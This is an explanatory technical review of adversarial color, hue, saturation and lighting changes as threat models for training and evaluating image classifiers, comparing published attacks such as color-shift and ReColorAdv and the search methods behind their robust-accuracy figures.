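# Adversarial color, hue and lighting changes as a threat model for training image classifiers

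## Color, light and adversarial training: the background

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and outputs a label such as "cat" or "truck". Pixel values change with the light, the camera and its settings, while the correct label usually stays the same. Adversarial training is one way to prepare a classifier for such changes. During training, an optimizer searches within preset limits for the change to each picture that increases the classifier's error the most, and the classifier then learns from the changed picture. Most research on adversarial training has studied changes that are made to each pixel separately and are too small to notice. A smaller body of work lets the optimizer alter color and light instead, for example by shifting every hue, making the colors weaker or stronger, darkening the picture or moving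 the light source.

A classifier that withstands the worst recoloring an optimizer can find may still fail in evening light or with another camera. Whether it does depends on how closely the optimizer's recolorings resemble the changes that light and cameras make to a picture, and therefore on how a pixel gets its value.

### From light to pixel

A lamp or the sun gives off a certain power at each wavelength. A surface reflects some fraction of it, again wavelength by wavelength, and the camera's sensor records what arrives through red, green and blue filters. Rota, Cogo and colleagues (2026), in *Illuminant-Adaptive 3D Lookup Tables for Camera Color Correction*, write the sensor's response in channel $k$ as

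$$\rho_k = \int E(\lambda)\, R(\lambda)\, S_k(\lambda)\, d\lambda$$

where $E$ is the spectrum of the light, $R$ the reflectance of the surface and $S_k$ the sensitivity of the filter. The integral boils a whole spectrum down to three numbers. From those three alone nobody can tell orange paint in white light from white paint in orange light.

White balance is the camera's correction for the color of the light. The camera estimates how a white surface would register under that light, then divides each color channel by its estimated value. Rota and colleagues explain that this division is guaranteed to correct only neutral colors, such as gray. Strong colors keep an error, which a further matrix reduces but does not remove. Camera makers usually calibrate that matrix for tungsten bulbs and daylight, but many LED lamps produce light unlike either.

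The next steps are aesthetic. *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021), a survey of how phone cameras process images, describes color tables that expert viewers tune by eye for each manufacturer, followed by a tone curve that reduces the sensor's 10 to 14 bits per channel to 8 or 10. Manufacturers may also sell the same camera with different color settings in different regions. The filters over the sensor also vary with make and model. Two phones photographing the same mug under the same lamp will therefore give different pixel values.

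The last step encodes the values for a screen. For all but the darkest values, the formula in the International Color Consortium's *sRGB* entry converts a linear intensity $C$ to $1.055\,C^{1/2.4} - 0.055$. A gray wall with intensity 0.2 in every channel becomes 124 on the scale from 0 to 255. If evening light, after an imperfect white balance, leaves 30 percent too much red and 40 percent too little blue, the same wall becomes 139 red, 124 green and 97 blue, ignoring the camera maker's color tables.

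Estimating the color of the light is hard, so the method in *Time-Aware Auto White Balance in Mobile Photography* (2025) uses the probability that a photo was taken around sunrise, noon or sunset. One version of the method aims for neutral grays and the other for the colors users prefer, so a leftover tint isn't always a mistake. When it is a mistake, it is difficult to correct afterwards because, as Afifi and Brown point out in *Supplementary Materials for What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, cameras apply white balance early in their processing and follow it with several nonlinear steps that differ from camera to camera.

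### Three ways to write down a color

Most classifiers receive images in RGB, which lists the intensities of red, green and blue. RGB does not separate brightness from color, so dimming the light changes all three numbers. Distances in RGB also poorly match the differences people see, as Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) note in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*.

HSV converts the same three numbers into hue (the position on the color wheel), saturation (how colorful the pixel is) and value (the largest of the three RGB numbers). It is convenient for changing a color while leaving the shading alone. But value is not the same as perceived brightness. Moving half a turn around the color wheel changes pure blue to pure yellow, which looks far brighter even though both have the maximum value of 1.

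CIELAB (often just Lab) and CIELUV are attempts to do better. Both separate lightness from color, and in both the straight-line distance between two colors is meant to match the difference a person sees. CIE (2020), the international commission that standardizes the measurement of light and color, computes lightness as

$$L^* = 116\,(Y/Y_n)^{1/3} - 16$$

for all but very dark colors, where $Y$ is the luminance of the color and $Y_n$ that of a reference white. On this scale white is 100, sRGB's pure blue is about 32 and its pure yellow about 97. Two further coordinates carry the color itself, and they are where Lab and CIELUV differ. For CIELUV, CIE defines the difference between two colors as the Euclidean distance between their points. The match with human vision is approximate, but it gives a limit on color change roughly the same meaning everywhere. A limit in RGB or HSV can allow an invisible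 change to one color and a glaring change to another.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to make its average loss small, the loss being a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed to begin with a precise statement of which changes an attacker may make, now usually called a threat model, and to minimize the loss under the worst of them. Their formula adds a perturbation to each pixel value. Written for any kind of change, it becomes

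$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\, \max_{\phi \in \Phi} \; L\big(\theta,\, T(x;\phi),\, y\big) \right]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its label and $\theta$ the network's weights. $T$ is a transformation with parameters $\phi$, such as a brightness offset, and $\Phi$ is the set of values $\phi$ may take. The perturbation family is the set of all images that $T$ can make from $x$ with $\phi$ in $\Phi$. The inner maximum is the worst-case search for the image in this family with the highest loss, and the outer minimum is training.

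Where $T$ is smooth enough to differentiate, the usual search is gradient ascent on $\phi$:

1. Pick starting values for $\phi$ at random within the bounds and change the image accordingly.
2. Run the classifier on the changed image and compute the loss.
3. Use backpropagation to find how the loss responds to each pixel value, then carry the calculation back through $T$ to find how it responds to each entry of $\phi$.
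4. Move $\phi$ a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If an entry leaves its bounds, put it back at the nearest value allowed.
5. Repeat a set number of times and keep the worst image found.

The trainer then updates the weights using that image and its original label. For a brightness offset, which adds one number to every pixel value, the slope in step 3 is the sum of the slopes at all the pixel values. Some of those slopes are positive and others negative, so they tend to cancel, which is one reason a color attack has to change pixel values a lot to cause errors.

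Danskin's theorem, a result about functions defined as a maximum, gives some theoretical support for training on the worst case a search finds. It implies that a weight change that lowers the loss at the worst case also lowers the worst-case loss, at least for small steps. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and a real network with a ten-step search meets neither condition fully. Mądry and colleagues still found empirical reason to trust the search. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. Their experiment changed pixels independently, so it doesn't establish how the search behaves on two or three color parameters, where the peaks may be few and of unequal height. With so few parameters, though, one can try a great many values directly. This also avoids having to differentiate HSV,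 which Laidlaw and Feizi found difficult.

### Small changes to every pixel, or one large change to all

The standard threat model for small images is a pixel-norm (ℓ∞) bound of 8/255. The attacker may raise or lower each of the three color values at each pixel independently, by at most 8 steps on the 255-step scale. Images in CIFAR-10, a common test set of tiny photographs in ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels, so the attacker controls 3,072 values.

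In the color-shift attack, by comparison, the attacker chooses two numbers, a hue offset and a saturation offset, and adds them to every pixel. A third of a turn in hue changes a red pixel of (200, 40, 40) to a green one of (40, 200, 40). Two channels each move 160 steps, which is twenty times the pixel-norm bound. Even the gray wall in evening light exceeded that bound, with a shift of 27 steps in blue.

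Large color changes can still leave an object easy to recognize. Laidlaw and Feizi attribute this to uniformity, because applying one rule to every pixel keeps matching pixels matched and preserves outlines and shading. They also proved that combining a pixel-norm bound with a uniform brightness change allows images that neither allows alone. Brightening a picture by 10 percent changes any pixel value above 80 by more than the 8/255 limit.

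Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that a classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after a worst-case search over a family of changes. Robust accuracy means little unless the family is named, and a weak search makes it look too high. Mądry and colleagues trained a well-known network on CIFAR-10 against the 8/255 bound, and it kept 46 percent accuracy under their strongest attack within that bound. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, then tried the color-shift attack on it, with up to 1,000 random pairs of offsets per image. Its accuracy fell from 87.3 percent on clean images to 8.4 percent under color shifts. VGG16, an ordinary network with no defense, scored 5.7 percent, so training against small independent changes gave almost no protection against a large shared one.

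### What "robust to color" can mean

The narrowest claim is that a classifier is robust to the family of changes it was trained against. For example, a classifier trained against hue offsets is attacked with hue offsets and scored on how many images it still classifies correctly. A wider claim is that this robustness transfers to other artificial color changes, such as a photo filter or the fixed contrast and brightness changes of a corruption benchmark. A still wider claim is that it transfers to changes that arise in the world without anyone controlling them, such as a sunset, a white-balance error or a new sensor.

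Evidence for the narrow claim would also apply to natural changes if they lay inside the trained family. An image classified correctly under every change in the family is classified correctly under any one of them, so accuracy on such natural changes could not be lower than the true robust accuracy. It would probably be much higher, because natural changes such as evening light are not chosen to make the classifier fail.

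Most natural color changes fall outside the family of uniform HSV offsets. A warm cast pulls all colors toward orange, whereas a hue offset turns them all by the same angle, so that a red car goes green while the lawn behind it goes blue. Offsets that gave a gray wall an evening tint would also turn the red car orange, which evening light does not do. Only experiments can show whether training on such offsets still helps with natural changes, and an early result was discouraging. Afifi and Brown trained some networks to label the regions of a scene using random RGB or HSV changes, and others using realistic white-balance changes. Each kind of training worked best on images with its own kind of change. They illustrated this comparison with example pictures and did not search for worst-case changes, so it is thin evidence of how large the gap is.

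### Why random changes are the baseline

A trainer who wants a classifier to cope with color changes can use random augmentation, which draws the changes at random instead of searching for adversarial ones. A random draw adds no passes through the network, whereas a ten-step search adds about ten forward and backward passes per image.

Random augmentation also works better against color changes than one might expect. When Hosseini and Poovendran trained VGG16 on original images together with randomly color-shifted ones, its accuracy under the color-shift attack rose from 5.7 to 69.1 percent, while its clean accuracy fell from 93.6 to 89.9 percent. The small number of parameters in a color shift probably explains much of this. If a tenth of the possible hue shifts cause a picture to be misclassified, random draws will include one about once in every ten passes through the data, so the network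 trains on harmful shifts without anyone searching for them. Random draws help much less when the attacker controls 3,072 pixel values. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss at a random point within the pixel-norm bound was considerably lower than at the peaks or anywhere on the straight lines between them.

High robust accuracy after worst-case training doesn't show that searching for the worst case was worth the extra computation. Showing that requires a comparison with a second network trained on random changes from the same family, within the same bounds. The comparison should also include a network with standard training, because some datasets already contain the variation in question. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), training specifically for hue changes did worse than the baselines on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers that already vary widely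 in color.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) lists among its attacks a hue shift drawn at random from the whole color wheel and a saturation factor drawn at random between 0.1 and 1.9. Accuracy under random draws like these is useful, but it isn't robust accuracy. In Hosseini and Poovendran's experiment, a single random hue shift made the undefended network fail on a little over 14 percent of images, while up to 1,000 tries per image made it fail on nearly all of them.

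Training described as adversarial can amount to random augmentation. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) studied robots that act on camera images and natural-language instructions. They wrote a min-max objective over saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness, but the inner search took too much computation for these models. They sampled the parameters uniformly at random instead, so their "adversarial training" was random augmentation in the sense used here. The training still helped under real lighting. With a colored spotlight on the workspace set to be as disruptive as possible, one undefended model never put a red ball in a bin, while the model trained on random changes did so in 67.5 percent of trials. The study included no model trained with a true worst-case search, so it is unknown whether one would have done better.

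In the same experiments, a version also trained with random hue changes did equally well under the spotlight but worse when the robot had to choose between a red and a blue ball in ordinary light. Its success rate on that task was 48.8 percent, compared with 95 percent for the version trained with the other augmentations but not hue changes, and 78.8 percent with no augmentation.

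## Global hue and saturation shifts

The color-shift attack has only two parameters, so one can work out most of its behavior by hand or by brute force. It also shows how much robust accuracy can depend on the details of the search. Two papers attacked similar networks with hue shifts and reported robust accuracies of 8 percent and 71 percent.

### The problem and the search

Hosseini and Poovendran started from a general problem: find an image that a person would label as before but that the classifier labels differently. No program can check what a person would see, so they relied on shape bias, the human tendency to name a new object by its shape more than by its size or texture. They treated the value channel of HSV as the carrier of shape and held it fixed. Changing hue and saturation separately at each pixel would satisfy that condition too, but it leaves visible noise. They therefore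 gave every pixel the same two offsets, $\delta_H$ and $\delta_S$:

$$\min |\delta_S| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \begin{cases} h' = (h + \delta_H) \bmod 1 \\ s' = \mathrm{clip}(s + \delta_S,\, 0,\, 1) \\ v' = v \\ F(x') \neq F(x) \end{cases}$$

Here $h$, $s$ and $v$ are the hue, saturation and value of a pixel, $x'$ is the shifted image and $F$ is the classifier. The hue circle has length 1, so a hue that passes 1 continues from 0. Saturation ranges from 0 (gray) to 1 (the most vivid color), and clipping keeps it in that range. The formula minimizes the saturation offset because large offsets make a picture look gray or garish.

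To solve this, Hosseini and Poovendran used a random search of up to $N = 1{,}000$ trials per image:

1. Draw a hue offset at random from the whole circle.
2. On trial $i$, counting from 0, draw a saturation offset at random between $-i/N$ and $i/N$.
3. Shift the image and run the classifier. If the label has changed, stop.
4. Otherwise go on to the next trial, and give up after the last.

The first trial changes only hue. The saturation offset can reach 0.1 a hundred trials later and take almost any value by the end. The search therefore tends to find small offsets first, but it doesn't guarantee the smallest. It uses only the predicted label, not gradients, so an attacker could run it without knowing the classifier's weights. It also doesn't look for the highest loss, but this doesn't affect measurements of robust accuracy, because a single misclassified version is enough to count the image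 as a failure.

The same two offsets can also make the classifier predict a chosen wrong label. Hosseini and Poovendran achieved this in 35.4 percent of attempts on VGG16, or for about three of the nine wrong labels per image on average.

### One pixel by hand

A red pixel with RGB values (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) has an HSV value of 0.8, its largest channel. Its saturation is the difference between its largest and smallest channels divided by the largest, which is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Its hue is 0, which is red. Adding a third of the hue circle gives a hue of 1/3, which is green, and converting back to RGB with the same saturation and value gives (0.2, 0.8, 0.2). A shift of exactly a third of the circle moves the red channel's number to green, green's to blue, and blue's to red.

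The HSV value is still 0.8, but the pixel is much brighter. Relative luminance, the physical counterpart of brightness, is a weighted sum of the linear intensities, with weights of about 0.21 for red, 0.72 for green and 0.07 for blue. Undoing the sRGB encoding turns 0.8 into 0.604 and 0.2 into 0.033. The luminance of the red pixel is then

$$0.2126 \times 0.604 + 0.7152 \times 0.033 + 0.0722 \times 0.033 \approx 0.15$$

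and that of the green pixel is about 0.44, almost three times as much. On the CIE lightness scale the pixel goes from 46 to 72.

This weakens the idea that the attack changes color and leaves shape alone. Suppose the red pixel is part of an object in front of a gray wall with RGB values of 0.6, whose luminance is 0.32. A hue offset doesn't change gray, so the object goes from darker than the wall to lighter. The outline is still there, but the contrast across it has reversed. Hosseini and Poovendran cite earlier evidence that networks do badly on photographic negatives, where all contrasts are reversed. Some of the errors they attribute to color may therefore come from reversed contrast between light and dark.

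Positive saturation offsets also add color to gray pixels. A truly gray pixel has no hue, so software has to assign one. The convention in Kornia's *HSV* documentation is zero, which is red, so the offset tints every gray pixel red. Almost-gray pixels are a bigger problem because they can look identical but have very different hues. For example, two neighboring pixels on a road might be (0.51, 0.50, 0.50), which has a red hue, and (0.50, 0.50, 0.51), which has a blue one. Adding 0.3 to the saturation of both gives roughly (0.51, 0.35, 0.35) and (0.35, 0.35, 0.51), a dull red beside a dull blue. Pixels with exactly the same color still match after the attack, but those with nearly the same color may not, which can create the kind of speckle in gray regions that the shared offsets were supposed to prevent.

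### Training on random shifts

For their random augmentation, Hosseini and Poovendran drew the hue offset from the whole circle and the saturation offset from the whole range between −1 and 1 in every epoch (one pass through the training data). These draws therefore covered the attack's full range but, unlike the attack, didn't favor small saturation offsets.

The resulting 69.1 percent accuracy under attack means that the network classified roughly seven images in ten correctly through all 1,000 random shifts. If even 1 percent of the possible shifts fooled it on a given image, the chance of 1,000 random draws missing all of them would be about 1 in 23,000, so the network had become correct on nearly the whole family of shifts for these images. For another two in ten, it was correct on the clean image but at least one shift fooled it. A worst-case search during training would concentrate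 on such shifts, but Hosseini and Poovendran didn't try one. They also warned that a network trained this way probably remains vulnerable to other large changes that preserve the object, because it may have learned to handle these particular shifts without learning anything more general about the objects.

### Eight percent or seventy-one?

In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) attacked hue, saturation and several other properties separately and in combination, mainly to develop a training method called generalized adversarial training. Their hue attack covers the full hue circle, and they ran it on a network trained against the usual pixel-norm bound. The table compares their CIFAR-10 results with the earlier ones.

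| Source | Network and training | Search | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Poovendran | VGG16, standard | Hue and saturation, up to 1,000 random trials | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| Hosseini and Poovendran | Mądry and colleagues' network, pixel-norm | Same | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| Hosseini and Poovendran | VGG16, random color shifts | Same | 89.9% | 69.1% |
| Hsiung and colleagues | ResNet50, standard | Hue, ten gradient steps | 95.2% | 81.8% |
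| Hsiung and colleagues | ResNet50, pixel-norm | Hue, ten gradient steps | 87.0% | 70.8% |
| Hsiung and colleagues | ResNet50, pixel-norm | Saturation, ten gradient steps | 87.0% | 84.8% |

The two pixel-norm networks have almost the same clean accuracy, yet one looks very vulnerable to color shifts and the other fairly robust. The gap is even larger between the networks with standard training, 5.7 versus 81.8 percent, so pixel-norm training can't be the reason. Differences between the network designs may contribute, but the attacks differ in more important ways.

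The attacks also differ in how much they can change saturation. Hsiung and colleagues' hue attack leaves saturation alone, and their separate saturation attack multiplies it by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3. Multiplication keeps gray pixels gray and barely affects the two road pixels above. Hosseini and Poovendran add or subtract up to 1, which removes all color at one extreme and makes every pixel fully vivid at the other. Their attack can produce every image that a hue-only attack can, and many more. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, combining the milder saturation attack with the hue attack lowered a standard network's accuracy to 45.8 percent, from 50.9 percent under hue alone. The wider range should lower accuracy considerably more.

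The strength of the search also matters. Hsiung and colleagues' formula moves the hue offset by 45 degrees per gradient step in a ten-step search, or by 64 degrees if they kept the step size from their seven-step training. A ten-step search can try at most eleven hues, including its random starting point. If the worst hue lies between two of them, the search will tend to jump back and forth across it.

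The gradient steps seem to have added little to the random start. The ten-step search made the standard ResNet50 fail on 14.4 percent of the images it had classified correctly, about the same share as a single random hue shift achieved against VGG16, though the comparison is rough because the networks differ. Accuracy also varied between runs, by about 2.5 points for one of the ImageNet networks, whereas a search that always found the worst hue would give the same accuracy every time.

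Gradient searches have failed in this way before. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) describes a search for harmful image rotations and translations, which also have only a few parameters. Gradient steps did much worse than other search methods, even with many steps, because the loss had many low peaks where the search got stuck. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the loss also had large flat regions.

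Another possible cause is the treatment of hues that run off the end of the scale. Hsiung and colleagues' formula clips hue to the range from 0 to 360 degrees instead of wrapping it around, though this is probably just loose notation. Clipping would produce a different attack, and not obviously a weaker one, in which an offset of −120 degrees turns everything from red through yellow to green into the same red. Their code release, *Composite-Adv*, lists version 0.6.3 of Kornia, an open-source image-processing library whose hue function wraps, as does PyTorch's *adjust_hue*. An independent re-implementation built on Kornia, the GitHub repository *semantic adversarial examples*, reached 81.65 percent for a standard ResNet50 under the hue attack, very close to the published 81.8.

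The attack also clips the hue offset itself to the range from −180 to 180 degrees, which may well weaken the search. Both ends of the range give the same hue, but a search that reaches 180 stops there instead of continuing from −180. Of the five successful hue offsets that the re-implementation lists, one is 3.142 radians, exactly at the limit. Another is only 11 degrees from the original hue, and it was enough to change the classifier's prediction from ship to frog.

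The most likely explanation for the gap is a combination of the much wider saturation range and the weak gradient search, with clipped hues contributing little or nothing. The published numbers aren't enough to determine how much each contributed. A better search can only find more failures, so 70.8 percent is the most that network could score against hue shifts alone, and its true score may be far lower.

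The same caution applies to comparisons between networks. Hsiung and colleagues found that hue shifts overturned 19.3 percent of pixel-norm networks' correct answers on CIFAR-10, compared with 14.4 percent for standard networks. On ImageNet, the figures were 39.9 and 34.3 percent. Pixel-norm training may make a network more dependent on color. But it also tends to make the loss smoother, which helps a gradient search, so the extra failures may only be easier to find.

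### Sweeping the hue circle

When only hue changes, an evaluator can try offsets at regular intervals around the whole hue circle instead of relying on a clever search. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies every version correctly.

The spacing follows from how HSV works. As hue changes, only one RGB channel changes at a time, and even the most vivid color takes a sixth of the circle to cross the full range of 255 steps. With $6 \times 255 = 1{,}530$ evenly spaced offsets, no channel of any pixel moves by more than one step between neighboring offsets. Every possible hue shift is then within half a step of a tested one, and rounding an image to whole steps introduces errors of that size anyway. The sweep is therefore very unlikely to miss a failure, although it doesn't mathematically prove robustness, because a network could in principle change its prediction within half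 a step.

Coarser searches miss more failures. Suppose a network fails on an image only within a 10-degree band of hues. Eight offsets spaced 45 degrees apart would hit the band about 22 percent of the time, and ten random draws about 25 percent. A hundred random draws would hit it 94 percent of the time, and a sweep at 1-degree intervals always would. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) describes the same pattern for geometric changes: taking the worst of $k$ random draws approaches a full grid search as $k$ grows.

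Sweeping the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images through 1,530 hue offsets takes 15.3 million forward passes. This is far less computation than Hsiung and colleagues used for training, which took more than 300 million forward and backward passes (150 epochs on 50,000 images, with seven gradient steps for each of six kinds of change). They rejected grid search because the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of parameters, and they showed that their gradient search beat a grid over five parameters at once. That growth is not a problem for hue alone, which is a single parameter. They swept single parameters only to plot the loss for selected images. Neither they nor Hosseini and Poovendran report a network's accuracy under a dense sweep of hue alone, which would resolve most of the disagreement.

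An easy way to check whether a grid is fine enough is to make it finer and see whether accuracy falls. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) did this for rotations and translations. A grid of 7,500 transformations reduced accuracy only slightly, so the coarser grid was good enough. The same check would work for hue and saturation together, where a grid of 360 hues and 41 saturation offsets has 14,760 points. That is slow for a full test set but manageable for a thousand images, and it would show how many failures 1,000 random trials had missed. If harmful shifts make up 0.1 percent of the draws for an image, the random search misses them 37 percent of the time, so the 69.1 percent for random color training is also an upper limit.

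A sweep also gives the average accuracy over all hues, which is the expected accuracy under a random hue shift. The difference between the average and the worst case measures how much the attacker gains by choosing the shift.

### A plausible event or a probe

It is hard to think of a natural event that rotates every hue in a scene by the same angle, and evening light does not. Neither does the common software bug of reading the color channels in reverse order. The bug swaps red and blue but leaves green in place, which reflects the color wheel instead of rotating it.

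People can easily shift an image's hue, since most photo editors have a hue slider. Someone who wants to get a banned picture past an automatic filter could try a few settings and upload whichever version works. The color-shift attack is therefore a realistic threat to a classifier facing such users, and the worst case is the right thing to measure. When a classifier receives pictures straight from a camera, the attack mainly tests whether the network relies on color where shape should be enough.

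Hue shifts are a flawed probe. They change luminance along with hue, so a failure doesn't show which of the two the network was relying on. Color can also be legitimate evidence, and it decides the label for some classes. The result also depends heavily on the training data. Hsiung and colleagues' hue attack lowered a standard network's accuracy only from 95.4 to 93.3 percent on SVHN, whose house numbers vary in color, but from 76.1 to 50.9 percent on ImageNet.

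Recoloring one object is more plausible than recoloring a whole scene, because cars and coats come in many colors. *ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested both on vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. The researchers rotated the hue by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, either across the whole image or only in one region, which was the object the question was about or the largest region irrelevant to the question. The correct answers didn't depend on color. Human experts removed edits that looked unnatural or changed too little, which left 493 original images. A model got credit for an image only if it answered correctly for the original and every recolored version.

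Larger models did much better. In the InternVL2.5 family, the share of images with all answers correct rose from 52.3 percent at 1 billion parameters to 69.8 percent at 8 billion and 83.0 percent at 26 billion. Some of that rise reflects general ability, since an image doesn't count as correct if the model gets the original version wrong. These models date from early 2025 or before, and today's best would probably score higher. But three hues 90 degrees apart are a very coarse sweep, which could easily miss a weak spot as narrow as the one where the ship was classified as a frog.

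## Smooth color-mapping functions

A hue offset turns every color in a picture by the same angle. Laidlaw and Feizi gave the attacker more freedom. Reds may darken while blues turn slightly green, as long as all pixels of the same color change in the same way. They named this a functional threat model, because a single function $f$ determines the new color of every pixel:

$$(x_1, \dots, x_n) \;\to\; (f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n))$$

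Here $x_i$ is the color of pixel $i$, and $f$ does not depend on the pixel's position in the image. The color-shift attack is a special case in which $f$ adds two offsets in HSV. A photographic negative is another, in which $f$ subtracts each channel from 1.

With no limits on $f$, an attacker could turn the whole picture one color. Laidlaw and Feizi therefore limit how far any color may move, and they also encourage similar colors to move in similar ways. If greens get lighter, for example, yellow-greens should too. This means that the shift, $f(x) - x$, should vary slowly with $x$. Requiring only that $f$ send similar colors to similar colors would not be enough, because a function that turns everything gray meets that requirement.

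### How ReColorAdv works

ReColorAdv, their attack, stores $f$ as a grid of colors, much like the color tables inside a phone camera. In RGB the grid has 25 points along each axis. The search runs as follows:

1. Give each grid point a new color. These new colors are the attacker's parameters.
2. Find each pixel's new color by trilinear interpolation. This means locating the small cube of eight grid points around the pixel's original color and averaging their new colors, with more weight on the nearer points.
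3. Compute the loss given below and move the grid colors a small step in the direction that lowers it.
4. Clip every grid point's shift to the bound for each color channel.
5. Repeat 100 times in training or 300 times in testing, and keep the recoloring with the lowest loss.

Steps 3 and 4 together make this projected gradient descent, with the clipping as the projection. Let $z_i$ be the classifier's score for label $i$, $y$ the correct label, and $s_j$ the shift at grid point $j$. The loss is

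$$\max\Big(z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i,\; 0\Big) \;+\; 0.05 \sum_{j} \sum_{k \in N(j)} \lVert s_j - s_k \rVert$$

where $N(j)$ contains the neighbors of point $j$. The first part is the correct label's lead over the best wrong label, and it drops to zero once the classifier makes a mistake. (The published formula has the two scores the other way round. That is presumably a misprint, since minimizing it would keep the classifier right.) From then on only the second part matters, the smoothness penalty, and the search evens out the recoloring. This suits testing, where any mistake counts. In training it means that the network probably learns from recolorings that only just fool it, not from those with the highest loss.

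For example, if grid points are 1/24 apart, a red pixel of (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) sits at (19.2, 4.8, 4.8) in grid steps. The nearest grid point, (19, 5, 5), has an interpolation weight of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.512. The farthest corner of the surrounding cube, (20, 4, 4), has a weight of 0.008. If the attacker raises green by 0.1 at the nearest point alone, the pixel's green value rises by 0.051, or 13 steps on the 255-step scale. A pixel's shift is a weighted average of the shifts at the cube's eight corners, so it stays within the bound if they do.

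A slightly darker red of (0.7, 0.2, 0.2) lies in another cube that shares no corners with the first, so only the smoothness penalty encourages the attack to change the two reds in similar ways. The whole grid has 15,625 points and therefore 46,875 parameters, about fifteen times the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image. Few pixels in a photograph have exactly the same color. On small images, the rule that equal colors stay equal therefore probably restricts the attacker less than the smoothness penalty does. The penalty discourages non-smooth mappings but doesn't forbid them, so the family of allowed mappings has no sharp boundary.

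Much of this freedom may be unnecessary. Laidlaw and Feizi also tried a separate curve for each RGB channel, as in photo editors. This requires only 75 numbers at the same grid spacing. A 100-step attack with these curves reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 9.3 percent, compared with 8.2 percent for the full RGB grid.

Reducing the color change to a single number seems to weaken the attack much more. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) compared 16 defended networks under many attacks. They found uniform changes of hue, saturation, brightness or contrast much weaker than ReColorAdv, and therefore left them out of the ranking. But they used the same kind of gradient search as Hsiung and colleagues, which can miss the worst value, so the real gap may be smaller.

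### Choosing the color space

In RGB, Laidlaw and Feizi let each channel change by up to 0.1, or about 25 steps out of 255, which is three times the usual pixel-norm bound. For CIELUV, they scale the three coordinates to run from 0 to 1 and let each change by up to 0.06. That corresponds to 6 units of lightness, enough to take a mid-gray pixel from 119 to 134. They give the limit for the two color coordinates, U and V, as 3 units, but their scaling formula gives 12.

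The CIELUV grid has 32 points along U and V but only 16 along lightness. With a finer lightness axis, the attack sometimes recolored light and dark versions of a hue very differently. It might turn the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple.

CIELUV helps the attacker because its distances match perceived color differences more closely than RGB distances do. The attacker can make larger RGB changes where people notice little, but must make smaller ones where they notice a lot. The CIELUV attack cut an undefended network's accuracy to 3.0 percent, compared with 5.9 percent for the RGB version. The difference was much larger on a network with pixel-norm training, where accuracy was 50.6 percent under the CIELUV attack and 74.9 percent under the RGB version.

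The comparison isn't entirely fair, since Laidlaw and Feizi set the two bounds by judgment. They relied on example pictures to assess visibility, and in one of them the RGB attack left bright green patches. CIELUV also wasn't the strongest color space in the 100-step test, where it reduced accuracy to 4.4 percent. YPbPr (a color space designed for video signals) reduced it to 2.6 percent, and an approximation of HSV reduced it to 2.1 percent.

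*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) measured how visible the attack is. Participants saw an original photo and an attacked one for a second each and said whether the two were the same. They called 42 percent of the pairs different at the 0.06 bound, 14 percent at half that bound and 75 percent at double. They also called 4 percent of identical pairs different. People therefore often notice ReColorAdv at 0.06, although the original paper had described the attack as imperceptible. It is about as visible as the standard pixel-norm attack at 8/255, which participants noticed 39 percent of the time.

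Attacks with the same name can differ greatly in strength, depending on their settings. Dia, Karaletsos and colleagues (2021), in *Localized Uncertainty Attacks*, ran an RGB version on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier with 92.2 percent clean accuracy, the same as Laidlaw and Feizi's. Under attack, their classifier still got 63.8 percent of images right, compared with 5.9 percent for Laidlaw and Feizi's.

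### Brightness plus small pixel changes

Laidlaw and Feizi's theorem concerns a function that multiplies every pixel of a grayscale image by the same factor $c$ between $1-\epsilon_2$ and $1+\epsilon_2$. The attacker may then change each pixel separately by up to $\epsilon_1$, with $\epsilon_1 < \epsilon_2$. If at least one pixel is brighter than $\epsilon_1/\epsilon_2$, the two steps together can produce an image that neither can produce alone.

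Scaling all pixels by the same factor and then changing them separately can produce results that neither step can produce alone. Suppose two pixels have values 100 and 200, the factor can be between 0.9 and 1.1, and each separate change can be at most 8. Darkening both pixels by 10 percent gives 90 and 180, and adding 8 to the first gives 98 and 180. Separate changes alone can't produce this pair, because the second pixel has moved by 20. Scaling alone can't either, because the factor of 0.9 that takes 200 to 180 would take 100 to 90.

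The general proof replaces the numbers with letters. Take an image whose second pixel is brighter than $\epsilon_1/\epsilon_2$, and change it to

$$\big((1-\epsilon_2)\,x_1 + \epsilon_1,\;\; (1-\epsilon_2)\,x_2\big)$$

with any further pixels scaled like the second. The second pixel has moved by $\epsilon_2 x_2$, which is more than $\epsilon_1$, so separate changes can't have done it. Scaling alone would need $c = 1-\epsilon_2$ to get the second pixel right, and the first would then be off by $\epsilon_1$.

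Laidlaw and Feizi state the theorem for a whole set of starting images, where it can fail because the new image may lie within reach of another image in the set. The argument holds for an attack on one given image, but it shows only that the combined family is larger. An experiment is needed to show whether the extra images fool a classifier.

### What training on recolorings gained in 2019

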